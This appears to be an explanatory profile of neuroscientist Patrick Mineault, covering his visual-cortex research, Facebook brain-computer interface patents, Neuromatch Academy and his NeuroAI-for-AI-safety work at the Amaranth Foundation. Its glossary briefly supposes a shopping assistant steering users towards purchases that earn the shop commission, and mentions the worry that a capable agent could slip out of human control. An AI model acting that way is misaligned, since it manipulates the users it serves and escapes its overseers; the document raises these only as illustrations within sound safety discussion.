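# Patrick Mineault: from visual neuroscience to AI safety

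## His career and his post at the Amaranth Foundation

Patrick Mineault is an engineer and a computational neuroscientist who builds mathematical models of how the brain works. He earned his degrees at McGill University in Montreal, where he studied vision, and later worked for Google, Facebook and Mila, the Quebec AI institute. Since 2024 he has worked at the Amaranth Foundation in New York, which funds research on ageing and the brain. There he studies how knowledge of the brain might make artificial intelligence safer.

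*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) gives a neuroscientist's reason for working on AI safety. Humans are the only agents we know of with general intelligence, and they mostly manage to cope with new situations, explore without getting killed, work out what a speaker meant, and cooperate. The paper traces these abilities to the brain's architecture and the way it learns, and argues that if researchers understood how the brain produces them, engineers could build some of the same mechanisms into AI systems. Mineault and his colleagues concede that humans also wage war and often fail to cooperate across social boundaries, so they propose copying only selected traits, such as robust perception and the capacity to reason about other minds. Their proposal therefore depends largely on whether the good traits can be separated from the bad ones.

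### The vocabulary

NeuroAI research uses neuroscience to improve AI, and AI to understand the brain. A familiar product is phone software that sorts photographs by who is in them. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the cat's visual cortex, begun in the late 1950s, strongly influenced the layered design of such software.

AI safety is work to reduce the harms that AI systems can cause, such as a medical chatbot recommending a dangerous dose. AI alignment is the part of this work aimed at making systems act on human values, intentions and goals. A shopping assistant that steers its user towards whatever earns the shop the biggest commission is badly aligned, even if it works well.

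Mineault's interest is in technical solutions, as opposed to law and policy, and mainly in AI agents, systems that act with some autonomy. The worry is that a very capable agent could pursue harmful goals and slip out of human control. To sort the technical problems, Mineault and colleagues borrow a scheme that the AI laboratory DeepMind introduced in 2018, which has three headings:

- Robustness means working under unfamiliar or hostile conditions. A self-driving car should recognise a stop sign with snow on it, or slow down if it cannot tell what the sign is.
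- Specification means getting a system to pursue what people actually intend. If a household robot hears "clear the table quickly" and sweeps the plates onto the floor, its designers have a specification problem.
- Assurance means keeping a system open to checking. When a bank's software turns down a loan, an inspector should be able to find out which facts about the applicant tipped the decision.

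Neuroscience already had some influence on robustness and assurance before Mineault began working on AI safety. Researchers had looked to the brain for defences against inputs designed to fool vision systems, and had adapted neuroscientists' methods to examine the inner workings of artificial networks. Robustness is the area closest to his own training, since most of his academic work was on how brains interpret visual input.

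### From McGill to Amaranth

In the Roots of Progress Institute's *Patrick Mineault*, he traces that interest to Hubel's *Eye, Brain and Vision*, which he picked up while studying physics and mathematics. He went on to do a doctorate in Christopher Pack's laboratory at McGill. His thesis, *Parametric modeling of visual cortex at multiple scales*, covered single neurons, populations of neurons, and human observers making judgements about what they saw. He then did a short postdoc at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where he worked with Dario Ringach on how the visual cortex responds while an animal is moving.

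He then left academic research for industry. At Google he studied how people look at and use web pages. At Facebook he worked on a brain-computer interface, a device meant to turn measured brain activity into typed text. He took a sabbatical to help build Neuromatch Academy, an online summer school in computational neuroscience and AI. He then co-founded Blindsight Therapeutics, a startup that hoped to treat cortical blindness, the loss of sight caused by damage to the brain's visual areas. After working as a freelance consultant, he joined Mila.

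The dates in the table below come from the CV on Mineault's blog. Most of what other people have published about his career probably comes from him too. The Transmitter's *Patrick Mineault*, a contributor's biography on a neuroscience news site, and the Foresight Institute's *Patrick Mineault* both cover much the same ground as the CV. The Foresight biography also lists the same journals that have published his research, in the same order, as the biography on the Amaranth Foundation's site, so those two count as one piece of evidence. Neurotree's *Patrick Mineault*, an entry in an online family tree of academics, is more independent of him, but signed-in users can edit it, and it still places him at Google years after he left. The last column of the table therefore gives the evidence for each post other than his CV, and the amount varies a lot.

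| Dates | Place | Degree or post | Evidence besides the CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | McGill University | B.Sc. in physics and mathematics | Biographies only |
| 2008–2014 | McGill University, Pack laboratory | PhD in neuroscience | Papers with Pack; Neurotree |
| 2014–2015 | UCLA, Ringach laboratory | Postdoctoral researcher | Papers with Ringach; Neurotree |
| 2015–2017 | Google, Mountain View | Software engineer and data scientist | Neurotree, for the employer only |
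| 2017–2019 | Facebook, Menlo Park | Brain-computer interface engineer | Three patents that belong to Meta |
| Around 2020 | Neuromatch Academy | Chief technology officer, on sabbatical | Papers about the school from 2021 |
| 2020–2022 | Blindsight Therapeutics, Montreal | Co-founder and chief technology officer | None |
| 2022–2023 | xcorr consulting, Montreal | Freelance AI consultant | None |
| 2023–2024 | Mila, Montreal | Senior machine-learning scientist | Biographies only |
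| 2024– | Amaranth Foundation, New York | NeuroAI researcher | The foundation's staff list; his affiliation on *NeuroAI for AI Safety* |

His academic years are the best documented part of his career. He co-authored papers with Pack from 2009 onwards and two with Ringach in 2016, so his supervisors in effect confirm in print that he worked with them. His years at Facebook are nearly as well documented. Meta, Facebook's parent company, owns three patents that name him as an inventor, and he is the only inventor on one of them, for a method of decoding brain signals. Patents show who did the work and for whom, but not whether the device worked.

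There is less evidence about his work at Google. Mineault writes that he ran some of the largest studies ever in psychophysics, the measurement of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, but his list of papers includes none about them. His own account is the only source for his work at Blindsight Therapeutics and his consulting. That is normal for a small startup and a one-man business, and nothing in the record contradicts him.

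Mineault's job titles vary between biographies. The Foresight Institute calls him a co-founder of Neuromatch and The Transmitter calls him the academy's founding chief technology officer, while on his CV he says only that he helped build the first edition in that role. He is an "engineer" at Facebook on the CV and a "research scientist" there in Devcon's *Patrick Mineault*, a speaker's biography that he wrote in the first person. These differences don't change the outline of his career, but they do make a title alone weak evidence of what he did in a job, including his present one.

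### The Amaranth Foundation

The foundation's money comes from cryptocurrency. *Eight years ago, this crypto billionaire went all in on Ethereum* (Vance, 2024) reports that in 2016 James Fickel, then 25, put $400,000 into Ethereum, which was little known and sold for about 80 cents a token. The $400,000 was everything he had earned from software and share trading. It would have bought roughly half a million tokens. By November 2024 a token cost more than $3,000, so they would have been worth about $1.5 billion if he had kept them all.

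Fickel moved to Texas during the pandemic, learned about the science of ageing by reading, and founded Amaranth in 2021. He has no scientific training. His first main partner in choosing investments was Alex Colville, then a doctoral student in genetics at Stanford University.

The foundation aims to lengthen healthy lives and to make the transition to artificial general intelligence (AI with the breadth of human ability) safe. On the second aim, Fickel told Vance that nobody knows which increases in an AI system's abilities are safe. He would therefore like AI to have values and internal representations similar to people's, and to stay within the range of human abilities until designers know how to go further safely. Mineault makes a similar case, which explains why a funder of anti-ageing drugs would employ a vision scientist.

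Vance puts Fickel's total spending at over $200 million by late 2024, across startups and university laboratories. The Amaranth Foundation's website gives a smaller, undated figure of more than $50 million donated and committed to research over a few years. The two figures are probably compatible, because much of Fickel's money buys shares in companies. In Amaranth's first 18 months, he spent $100 million on about 30 companies and research groups, with 70% going to startups and the rest to ambitious academic projects. The Amaranth name has covered both kinds of spending. AFAR, an American federation for ageing research that gave Fickel a seat on its board, describes Amaranth as a company and mentions a separate Fickel Family Foundation. Amaranth also has a sister organisation, Starbloom Capital, which is a venture investor. The $200 million figure is unsuitable for comparing Amaranth with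 other funders of AI safety, because most of that money has little to do with AI.

The early investments in ageing included a company developing drugs to lengthen dogs' lives and another looking for a way to clear plaque from arteries. The brain projects came later, and the largest that Vance reports is Enigma, at Stanford University, which received $30 million. Its goal, according to Stanford's job advertisement *Machine Learning Research Scientist (1 Year Fixed Term)*, is a foundation model of the brain. A foundation model is a large model that learns from broad data and then adapts to many tasks; this one would capture how perception, thought and behaviour relate to the brain's activity from moment to moment. Fickel told Vance that part of the attraction was the chance of a digital representation of the brain that could help train AI systems.

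Amaranth has also backed E11 Bio, which develops techniques for mapping brains, and Forest Neurotech, which makes implants that send ultrasound into the brain to study mental and neurological disorders. Fickel was an early investor in Bexorg, a company that grew out of experiments at Yale University in which scientists restored some cell activity in the brains of slaughtered pigs. Bexorg wants to test drugs on donated brains. Enigma and E11 Bio are the projects that matter for Mineault's work because they could supply the detailed brain data and models he calls for in his AI safety proposals.

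### What he does there

Mineault calls himself a "NeuroAI researcher" on his CV and sums up his work as making AI safe through insights from neuroscience. The Transmitter and the Amaranth Foundation both call him "NeuroAI lead". Amaranth lists him in its core team of five and says he oversees its neuroscience and AI research. By 2026 the emphasis had shifted to funding, and his Roots of Progress profile described him as "now funding frontier research" at Amaranth.

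These titles fit a single job at a small funder, where somebody has to know the science well enough to judge what deserves a grant. Much of his publicly visible work in that job is written advice. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a long technical roadmap, is addressed to funders and practising neuroscientists. In June 2026 he published *Building AI Neuroscience* on the foundation's blog, under a joint byline with Amaranth. For AI agents to speed up brain research, Mineault (2026) wrote, funders should pay for broad, reusable maps of brain data and for digital twins, which are models that stand in for a living brain and predict how it would respond.

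His role in individual grants is less clear. None of the biographies mentions a grant that he chose, and the foundation credits its research director, Joanne Peng, with leading its investments in Enigma, E11 Bio and Forest Neurotech. He probably shapes what Amaranth considers worth funding in neuroAI, but there isn't enough evidence to credit him with any particular grant.

Six of the fifteen people who signed the roadmap have ties to Amaranth or to projects it pays for. Mineault, Peng and Niccolò Zanichelli gave Amaranth as their affiliation, and Andrew Payne gave E11 Bio. Andreas Tolias co-leads Enigma, according to Stanford University's *Andreas Tolias*. Adam Marblestone sits on Amaranth's advisory board and runs Convergent Research, which launched E11 Bio. The overlap is hardly sinister in a field this small, where the people able to judge such projects often run them. Still, a reader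 should know that several of them work in brain recording, mapping and modelling, where the roadmap recommends heavy investment.

In 2026 Mineault began a writing fellowship, the Blog-Building Intensive, while keeping his post at Amaranth. The Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes the study of scientific and technological progress, has run the program since 2023. It picks writers through an open application, and they get feedback from professional editors and from each other, according to the institute's *The Roots of Progress Fellowship*. *Meet the 2026 Blog-Building Intensive Fellows* (2026), the institute's announcement, lists him in the fourth cohort, 42 people chosen from nearly 400 applicants. The announcement describes him as funding neuroscience and AI research at Amaranth. His profile on the institute's site also places him there, and neither source mentions a newer job.

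## Experiments and models of the visual brain

For his doctorate with Christopher Pack, Mineault studied what single visual neurons compute. An experimenter can show an animal a picture and count the electrical spikes a neuron fires, but can't tell from the counts alone which features of the picture caused them. So a modeller writes a formula that predicts the neuron's firing rate from the picture, adjusts it to fit the recording, and then tests it on pictures not used in the fitting. If the formula still predicts well, it is a candidate description of what the neuron does.

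A neuron's receptive field is the part of the visual scene in which a stimulus can change its firing. Near the start of the visual system, experimenters can map receptive fields with simple spots and bars. Neurons in later areas respond to faces, objects or whole patterns of motion, and finding out what drives them is much harder. Most studies have kept to the early areas, according to *Electrophysiological dataset from macaque visual cortical area MST*, which describes recordings from a later area.

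The thesis also went beyond single neurons, as do some of the papers Mineault lists on his blog. A 2009 paper improved a method for estimating which parts of an image influence an observer's decision. A 2013 paper examined local field potentials, the combined electrical activity of many cells near an electrode. His 2012 study of single neurons, described below, was on an area that responds to complex motion.

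That area belongs to the dorsal pathway, one of two routes through the visual brain. *The Third Visual Pathway for Social Perception* (2025) credits the two-pathway model to Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin, and to David Milner and Melvyn Goodale, who published it in the 1980s. In their model, the ventral pathway recognises objects, and the dorsal pathway locates them and guides physical actions. When you reach for a cup, the ventral pathway identifies it and the dorsal pathway helps steer your hand. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) points out that the two pathways exchange information about objects, so the division is not strict. Some researchers now propose a third pathway for social perception.

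### How neurons combine motion signals

As you walk forward, the scene streams outwards from the point you are heading for. Neurons in the medial superior temporal area (MST) respond to patterns like this, and to rotation and stretching. They get most of their input from the middle temporal area (MT), where neurons have smaller receptive fields and mostly prefer motion in one direction. Researchers had documented the preferences of MST neurons for 25 years, but didn't know how those preferences arose from the simpler signals in MT.

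For *Hierarchical processing of complex motion along the primate dorsal visual pathway* (2012), Mineault, Khawaja and colleagues recorded from 61 MST neurons in two awake macaques. The monkeys kept their eyes on a red spot while dots moved elsewhere on the screen. In one set of trials, the dots drifted through random mixtures of straight motion, spirals and stretching, which gave the team each neuron's responses to several thousand patterns. They fitted their models to these responses, then tested the models on a separate set of 24 fixed patterns shown at nine positions.

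The most successful model has four stages:

1. A bank of simulated MT neurons processes the dots. Each one responds to a particular direction and speed in a small part of the scene.
2. The model raises each simulated neuron's output to a power, β. If β is below 1, strong signals shrink more than weak ones.
3. It multiplies each result by a weight, positive for inputs that excite the MST neuron and negative for inputs that inhibit it, and adds them up.
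4. An output function converts the sum into a firing rate.

In symbols, the rate is g(Σ wᵢ · max(0, xᵢ)^β), where xᵢ is the output of one simulated MT neuron, wᵢ is its weight and g is the output function. Even a coarse grid with 12 by 12 positions, three speeds and eight directions needs 3,456 weights, as Mineault (2012) notes in *Hierarchical processing of complex motion*, a blog post on the study. A model with that many weights can easily fit noise. Mineault therefore used boosting, which builds up the model in small steps, and stopped when predictions for held-out data no longer improved. The typical MST neuron ended up with nine important inputs.

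The table shows how well the main versions predicted responses to the 24 test patterns. A score of 1 would mean the model predicted all the variation in a neuron's responses except the random part that no model could predict.

| Model | Median score |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the motion on the screen | 0.19 |
| Weighted sum of simulated MT neurons | 0.31 |
| The same, with each MT output raised to a power | 0.50 |
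| Simulated MT neurons that also suppress one another | 0.48 |

The power matters because the plain sum tended to predict too strong a response to straight motion and too weak a response to spirals. If β is 0.5, a single input of strength 16 contributes 4, while four inputs of strength 4 contribute 2 each, or 8 in total. The neuron therefore responds best when several inputs are active together, even weakly, as they are during spiral motion. With a steeply growing output function, the effect is close to multiplying the inputs, since a·b = exp(log a + log b). Adding the power improved predictions for 75% of the neurons.

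This is good evidence that MST neurons combine their inputs nonlinearly, but much weaker evidence about the biological mechanism. The team tried 125 versions of the model for each neuron to see whether known forms of suppression in MT could explain the compression, and none consistently did better than the simple power. Mineault concluded that the compression probably arises in MST. One possible mechanism is synaptic depression, in which a connection weakens with use, but the experiment didn't measure connections. Mineault and colleagues also concede that the inputs in their model may not correspond exactly to the real ones. Even within the model, several neurons that preferred expansion had quite different sets of inputs, so a neuron's preferences don't reliably indicate its inputs.

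The paper also suggests a use for this arrangement. In a simulation, a simple decoder estimated an object's velocity from the model neurons' activity. Its error for motion towards or away from the viewer was 60% lower when the model included the power. The simulation covered only single objects and a stationary observer, a far simpler situation than walking down a street.

### Vision in running mice

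Mineault's work with Ringach at UCLA used mice. *Enhanced Spatial Resolution During Locomotion and Heightened Attention* (Mineault, Tring and colleagues, 2016) examined the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision. The mice switched spontaneously between resting with narrow pupils and running with wide pupils, which indicate arousal.

Spatial frequency describes how closely the stripes in a pattern are packed. Neurons that prefer high spatial frequencies carry information about fine detail. A review, *Action and learning shape the activity of neuronal circuits*, summarises the finding that running increases neurons' responses without changing which patterns they prefer, and that the increase is largest in neurons that prefer fine detail. This suggests that the cortex represents the scene at higher resolution while the mouse runs.

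Such a change could make signals harder for the rest of the brain to interpret, because their strength would depend on what the animal is doing. In a blog post, *Enhanced spatial resolution during locomotion* (2016), Mineault describes a test with decoders, algorithms that infer what the mouse was looking at from its neurons' activity. A single decoder was as accurate as two separate ones for running and rest, as long as its bias, a constant added to its calculation, changed when the mouse ran. The brain could make that change using a copy of its own running command. The result makes it plausible that the brain reads these signals in a simple way, but showing that it does would take another experiment. It would also take a behavioural test to establish that a running mouse notices finer detail, since a decoder's accuracy can't show this.

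Later research supports the broad finding more than the proposed cause. Christensen and Pillow (2022), in *Reduced neural activity but improved coding in rodent higher-order visual cortex*, analysed a very large set of recordings from six visual areas. Running was associated with less activity in some areas, but decoders did better during running in all six. Christensen and Pillow attribute the improvement to individual neurons responding more reliably. The benefit also depends on what the animal sees. Horrocks and Saleem (2025), in *Locomotion selectively enhances visual speed encoding in mouse medial higher visual areas*, found that running improved the coding of a pattern's direction across the visual cortex, but of its speed only in certain areas. In the 2016 design, running and arousal occurred together, so its comparison between states can't separate their effects.

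### From fitting neurons to training networks

In 2021 Mineault helped to write two papers that took a different approach from his 2012 study, in which he had adjusted a model to match each neuron. The newer approach is to train an artificial neural network on a task that an animal might need to perform, without using any brain data, and then compare its internal units with neurons. If they match, the task may explain why the neurons have the properties they do. Networks trained to name objects in photographs had already predicted neural responses in the ventral pathway well, but the dorsal pathway had no comparable model.

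In *Your head is there to move you around* (2021), Mineault, Shahab Bakhtiari, Blake Richards and Pack proposed that an animal's need to orient itself as it moves could explain the dorsal pathway. They trained a network to estimate self-motion (how the camera was moving and turning) from video. They compared its units with recordings from neurons in the dorsal pathway of monkeys and found that the network accounted well for the kinds of motion those neurons prefer.

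A camera's view only approximates what an animal sees. *A deep learning model of self-motion using gaze-centered image sequences*, which builds on the study, points out that when people walk, their heads move rhythmically and their eyes rotate to hold a point steady. This creates complex motion on the retina, which most stimuli in self-motion research leave out.

In *The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways* (2021), Bakhtiari, Mineault and colleagues asked whether one training objective could account for both pathways. They trained each network on video clips to predict its own internal summary of the coming frames, a task that needs no human labels. One version of the network had a single branch, and another split into two identical branches after the first layer.

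For the comparison, the team used public recordings from five areas of mouse visual cortex, made while mice watched natural films. Individual units in a network have no obvious counterparts among a mouse's neurons, so the team measured how similar the responses to each pair of film clips were, both in a brain area and in a layer of the network, and scored how well the two sets of similarities agreed. They used the agreement between the same brain area in different mice as a ceiling for this score.

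The single-branch network resembled the ventral areas, but it matched the most dorsal area no better than an untrained network did. When the team trained the two-branch network, one branch came to resemble the ventral areas and the other the dorsal ones. The two-branch network matched the most dorsal area far better than the single-branch network had, but it matched the second dorsal area little better. It was also smaller, with 285,000 adjustable parameters compared with 435,000, and predicted the videos about equally well.

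Bakhtiari and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of processing compete. To predict a video, a network has to recognise shapes regardless of how they move, as well as movements regardless of what is moving. A network with a single branch seems to favour shape, while adding a second branch lets it learn motion too. The training objective also mattered. When they trained the two-branch network to label human actions instead, both branches became ventral-like.

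They also tested the two branches separately and found that the ventral-like branch was better at sorting pictures of objects, while the dorsal-like branch was better at judging which way a cloud of dots was moving. When only 20% of the dots moved together, the dorsal-like branch picked the right direction out of four nearly 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The word "emerges" in the title applies only to the different roles of the two branches, which came from training; the researchers built the branches themselves. The experiment therefore offers a reason why two pathways might specialise, but doesn't explain how a brain comes to have two. The researchers acknowledge that the division is less clear in mice than in primates, and that other training objectives might work as well.

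In a later study, Bakhtiari and Richards (2022) first trained one branch to estimate self-motion, then trained both branches together to predict video. The initial training was enough to control which role each branch took, so the ideas in the two 2021 papers can work together. Another later study, *A single computational objective drives specialization of streams in visual cortex*, by Finzi, Margalit and colleagues, reported results less favourable to the self-motion idea. They compared networks with a very large set of human brain scans, and networks trained for the behaviours that each pathway is supposed to serve matched the scans poorly. A network with a single objective did better, provided that its design encouraged neighbouring units to respond alike.

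That supports explaining both pathways by one objective rather than each by its own task. But Finzi and colleagues used brain scans of people, while the self-motion study used recordings of single neurons in monkeys. Bakhtiari and colleagues had already argued that scans may miss the fast responses of dorsal areas, so the disagreement could come partly from the different measurements.

### Does a good prediction explain anything?

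A model can predict a neuron's responses and still work quite differently from the brain, and several network designs often fit the same data. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) compared leading models that seemed to predict brain activity equally well. Researchers used the models to create images meant to control how strongly neurons fired, showed the images to monkeys, and found differences between the models.

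This kind of intervention is a more demanding test than those in Mineault's four studies, which predicted, matched or decoded recorded activity. In a related proposal, *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, Toneva (2026) argues that neuroscientists should treat AI models as biologists treat laboratory animals, altering them to see what changes. Mineault's studies support specific claims about what neurons represent and which tasks could produce similar representations, but they don't establish that the brain learns or calculates in the same way as the models.

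None of the four studies tested AI safety. The closest result is the dorsal-like branch's ability to judge motion among noisy dots, a narrow kind of robustness. Nobody in that study tried to fool the network deliberately or gave it control of anything. Resembling a mouse's visual cortex evidently doesn't remove the weaknesses found in other networks. According to the paper, network models of the brain are also vulnerable to bias and to adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input so that the network gets it wrong.

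The question of prediction and understanding has become more pressing as the models have grown. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on foundation models of the brain, in the hope that more data will keep improving them, as it did for language models. Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink all released or began building such models in 2026. One Stanford project aims to build a digital twin of the human brain, using data that scientists plan to collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful.

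On 11 November 2026, *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Mineault and Bing Wen Brunton, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington. They discussed whether a model that predicts brain activity well also helps explain the brain, and whether a good explanation has to include the body. They planned to continue in person four days later at the Society for Neuroscience's annual meeting in Washington, D.C. Earlier that year, Mineault had urged funders to pay for digital twins.

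Sceptics worry mainly about the models' size. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, caution that success at prediction doesn't guarantee understanding. *Why neural foundation models work*, an essay in The Transmitter, asks whether anyone will be able to reduce a model with so many parameters to ideas a person can think with, as Newton's laws explain why someone on a swivel chair spins faster when they pull their arms in. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding*, also in The Transmitter, argues that short explanations have a practical advantage because scientists can apply them in new areas. For example, a model of decision-making that began in the study of perception later explained the activity of single neurons.

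By that standard, Mineault's oldest study of the four does rather well. It left half of the predictable variation unexplained, but its main finding is simple: MST neurons respond best when several of their inputs are active at once. A foundation model might predict the same neurons' responses much more accurately without anyone being able to say why. It would still be useful, since scientists could run thousands of simulated experiments on it and look for simple rules in the results, though they may not find any.

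The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that the body's mechanics shape what the brain has to do, because a brain receives information only through sense organs and acts only through muscles and other effectors. A model trained only on recordings of brain activity could miss this. *Your head is there to move you around* partly answers this objection, since it explains visual neurons by an animal's need to stay oriented as it moves. But its network had no limbs to control and only had to estimate a camera's motion.

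## Engineering, teaching and public writing

After his postdoc, Mineault spent most of a decade in jobs that produce software and devices more often than papers. The 2021 network studies were the main exception. Outsiders therefore have little evidence of how well most of that work turned out. His teaching is easier to judge because Neuromatch Academy published attendance figures and put the whole course online.

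The first of these jobs was at Google, and Mineault announced it on his blog in November 2015. He researched how people use web pages, which was close to the part of his thesis on human observers, but he has written most about how the job affected his programming. As a student he wrote a lot of code that caused him trouble later, and he credits Google with teaching him how to organise code.

### Typing by thought at Facebook

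Facebook announced in 2017 that it would build a device to let people type by thinking. Scientific American's *Facebook Launches "Moon Shot" Effort to Decode Speech Direct from the Brain* described a device strapped to the head that would use light to detect intended speech and type up to 100 words a minute, about ten times faster than the best speech decoders of the time. Mineault joined Facebook that year and stayed until 2019.

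His CV lists three patents from the project, and Patent Leaderboard, a database of US inventors, lists a fourth, on predicting text from reconstructed brain signals. The patent office granted all four between October 2020 and October 2022, after he had left. *Brain computer interface for text predictions* (Chevillet, Dugan and colleagues, 2020) describes how the whole system would work. Mineault is one of its eight inventors.

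1. The user wears a cap lined with small rounded posts, which push through the hair and touch the scalp. An optical fibre in each post shines infrared light into the head and collects the light that scatters back.
2. Software turns changes in the returning light into an estimate of brain activity. Each reading covers a patch between 1 and 10 millimetres across, so it combines the activity of many thousands of neurons.
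3. A set of models converts features of that activity into the likelihood of particular speech sounds, of which the patent counts 44 in English, or of movements such as closing the lips.
4. Another model combines these likelihoods with the context to choose a word. If the conversation is about cookies, it favours "bake" over the similar-sounding "rake".

The models would be trained on data from earlier volunteers, who thought of known words while wearing the equipment. Because such data are scarce, the inventors suggest choosing each new training example where a model's predictions are least certain.

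Timing is the hard part, because at 100 words a minute each word gets 0.6 seconds. The most familiar optical method measures oxygen in the blood, and blood flow takes several seconds to respond to neural activity, so the signals from successive words would overlap. Chevillet and colleagues also propose using a faster signal, from tiny changes in how neurons scatter light when they are active. The patent reports no test of a working cap, though patent law doesn't require one. In one variant, the software would predict words from the way light travels through the head, without anyone having to understand the underlying neurobiology, whereas Mineault's doctoral work put that understanding first.

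He is the sole inventor on *Neural decoding with co-learning for brain computer interfaces*. In co-learning, the user and the decoder adapt to each other. Suppose a user thinks "yes" and sees "no" on the screen. The user can try imagining the word differently, and the software can adjust its settings to fit the user's signals. Ordinary training holds the user's mental strategy fixed and looks for the decoder settings with the smallest error. Co-learning lets both change, which may reduce the error more than changing either alone. The risk is that each keeps adjusting to behavior that the other has already changed.

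Facebook gave up on typing by thought in July 2021. By then it had a wearable prototype, but the device measured blood oxygen, a slow signal (Facebook, *BCI milestone*, 2021). The company switched to wristbands that read the electrical signals travelling to the hand, because they had a shorter path to market. It released the project's software and offered its head-mounted prototypes to outside researchers.

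Some of the research carried over. Emily Mugler, who shares three of the four patents with Mineault, said the team's methods for giving users feedback and decoding signals in real time could speed up work on the wristbands. Those methods are close to the subject of Mineault's own patent, although there is no evidence that the wristband team used his method.

Alongside the decision, Facebook announced a research success that had little to do with the cap. The company had helped fund work at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where Edward Chang's team worked with a man who had lost his speech after a series of strokes more than 16 years earlier. After surgeons placed electrodes on the surface of his brain, he could make words appear on a screen by trying to say them. Facebook had no interest in selling anything that needed surgery. Two years before, Mark Chevillet had told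 Fortune (2019) that an earlier UCSF study was "proof of concept" for silent speech, but the volunteers in that study were speaking aloud.

Meta has since returned to the problem with a different method. InfoQ's *Meta's Noninvasive Brain–Computer Interface Brain2Qwerty Achieves 61% Accuracy* (2026) reports that a new system gets 61% of words right on average, compared with 8% for other methods that don't require surgery. According to The Decoder, the system comes from a separate research group under Jean-Rémi King. Road to VR's *Meta’s Brain AI Takes a Step Closer to Telepathy* describes how nine volunteers each spent ten hours physically typing in a scanner that measures the brain's magnetic fields. The result makes decoding text from outside the skull look much more feasible than it did in 2021. But the cap was supposed to be wearable and to work without any movement, so the result doesn't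 show that it would have worked.

### Blindsight Therapeutics and Mila

From 2020 to 2022, Mineault was chief technology officer of Blindsight Therapeutics, which sought a treatment for cortical blindness. A stroke can cause this condition in part of the visual field. *Restoring Vision After Cortical Blindness*, Find Trial's summary of a University of Rochester project, reports up to half a million new cases a year and notes that there is no accepted treatment.

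Some patients can still point to objects or detect motion in the area where they report seeing nothing. Neuroscientists call this blindsight. It probably happens because some signals from the eyes bypass the damaged part and reach other visual areas, including the motion area MT. A treatment might strengthen the vision that remains.

Mineault describes the company's approach only as inspired by advances in neuroAI. He argues more broadly that good models of the brain can reveal new ways to affect behaviour, including ways to help people with neurological disorders. For example, scientists could use a model of the surviving visual areas to find images that activate them strongly, then use those images in training exercises. The company may not have done this, as Mineault's CV lists no paper on its method.

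There is also no sign that the company produced a treatment. Mineault writes that he built its intellectual property portfolio, but the only granted US patents Patent Leaderboard lists for him, in data to the end of 2025, are from Facebook. The company may have filed applications that failed, or patents that named other people. In November 2022, he wrote *How science startups actually work* on xcorr as someone who had founded a startup and now ran a consulting business. It is unclear whether Blindsight closed or continued without him.

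He worked on foundation models for neuroscience at Mila from 2023 to 2024, so he had some experience of building large brain models when he later urged funders to pay for them. His CV lists no papers from the Mila work either.

One piece of his technical work from his years in industry has published results. In 2018 he co-authored a paper on a community benchmark for software that estimates neurons' firing from microscope recordings. The benchmark improved the estimates, but the paper has 29 authors, so it is weak evidence of what he contributed.

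### Neuromatch Academy

After leaving Facebook, Mineault taught introductory programming at a local college, to about 15 students a semester. In xcorr's *Building Neuromatch Academy* (2021), he recalls that preparing good materials took far longer than he had expected, and by the end he was ready to throw them away. During the pandemic he took part in Code in Place, a Stanford course in which more than 800 volunteers led small groups through lessons that the university had refined over years. He came away persuaded that a school large enough to justify the work of preparing excellent materials could still give students personal attention.

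The pandemic stopped CoSMo, an in-person summer school on computational models of the senses and movement. Its organisers decided to teach online and teamed up with the people behind the Neuromatch conferences, which used an algorithm to introduce scientists with similar interests. The algorithm pairs people to minimise the total distance between their research topics, subject to certain constraints (Achakulvisut, Ruangrong and colleagues, *neuromatch*, 2020). The school adapted it to put students into groups. Mineault answered a call for volunteers on Twitter, took charge of the technical committee, and within a few weeks was chief technology officer.

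The team had about three months to build a three-week course, which van Viegen, Akrami and colleagues (2020) describe in *Neuromatch Academy*. Each of the 15 teaching days began with a recorded lecture, continued with programming exercises and ended with another lecture and a live session with experts. Students worked through the exercises in "pods", typically of nine people with a paid teaching assistant, and did research projects in groups of three to five. The organisers arranged pods by time zone, interests and language, and adjusted the fee to wages in each student's country. They also obtained a US government licence to admit students living in Iran, whom sanctions would otherwise have excluded.

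It was demanding for everyone. The Simons Foundation (2020), one of the funders, reported that a typical day took six hours or more, not counting project work. Sean Escola, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, spent 40 hours preparing a 30-minute lecture.

Mineault's job was partly technical and partly managerial. The exercises were notebooks, which are web documents that mix text with code students can run. Notebooks break easily when several people edit them, and if one had failed during the course, the organisers would have had to send a correction to nearly 200 teaching assistants. So the technical team set up an automatic check that ran each notebook from the beginning whenever somebody changed it. Mineault credits a colleague named Marco with the first version and Michael Waskom with the much larger system that grew out of it.

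His own account is mostly about getting volunteers to finish things on time. He ran a daily meeting and used charts that gave every task a deadline and a responsible person, a habit from working with hardware engineers at Facebook. When the ideal method for matching students with teaching assistants wasn't ready, he insisted on using one that was good enough. He also admits to mistakes, such as letting people make decisions in the daily meetings when many of those affected weren't there. *Neuromatch Academy*, a later paper on the school by ’t Hart, Achakulvisut and colleagues, credits him with work on curriculum design and management, code editing and video editing, but not with lectures or tutorials. Both accounts suggest that he helped to organise the school and produce its materials, while other people supplied most of the science.

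The table combines the organisers' figures for the first two years with those that Neuromatch's *July 2026* (2026) gives for the latest one.

| Year | Students | Countries | Teaching assistants | Students who attended at least half the classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,757 | 64 | 191 | 86% |
| 2021 | 1,873 | 87 | 226 | 58% |
| 2026 | 1,257 | 111 | 109 | Not in the announcement |

The first two rows cover only the computational neuroscience course. About 6,000 more people registered to work through the materials by themselves in 2020, and over 9,000 did so in 2021. Neuromatch now also teaches other subjects, including deep learning and neuroAI, and has reached more than 13,000 researchers in 135 countries over six years, according to Roberts in *Neuromatch*.

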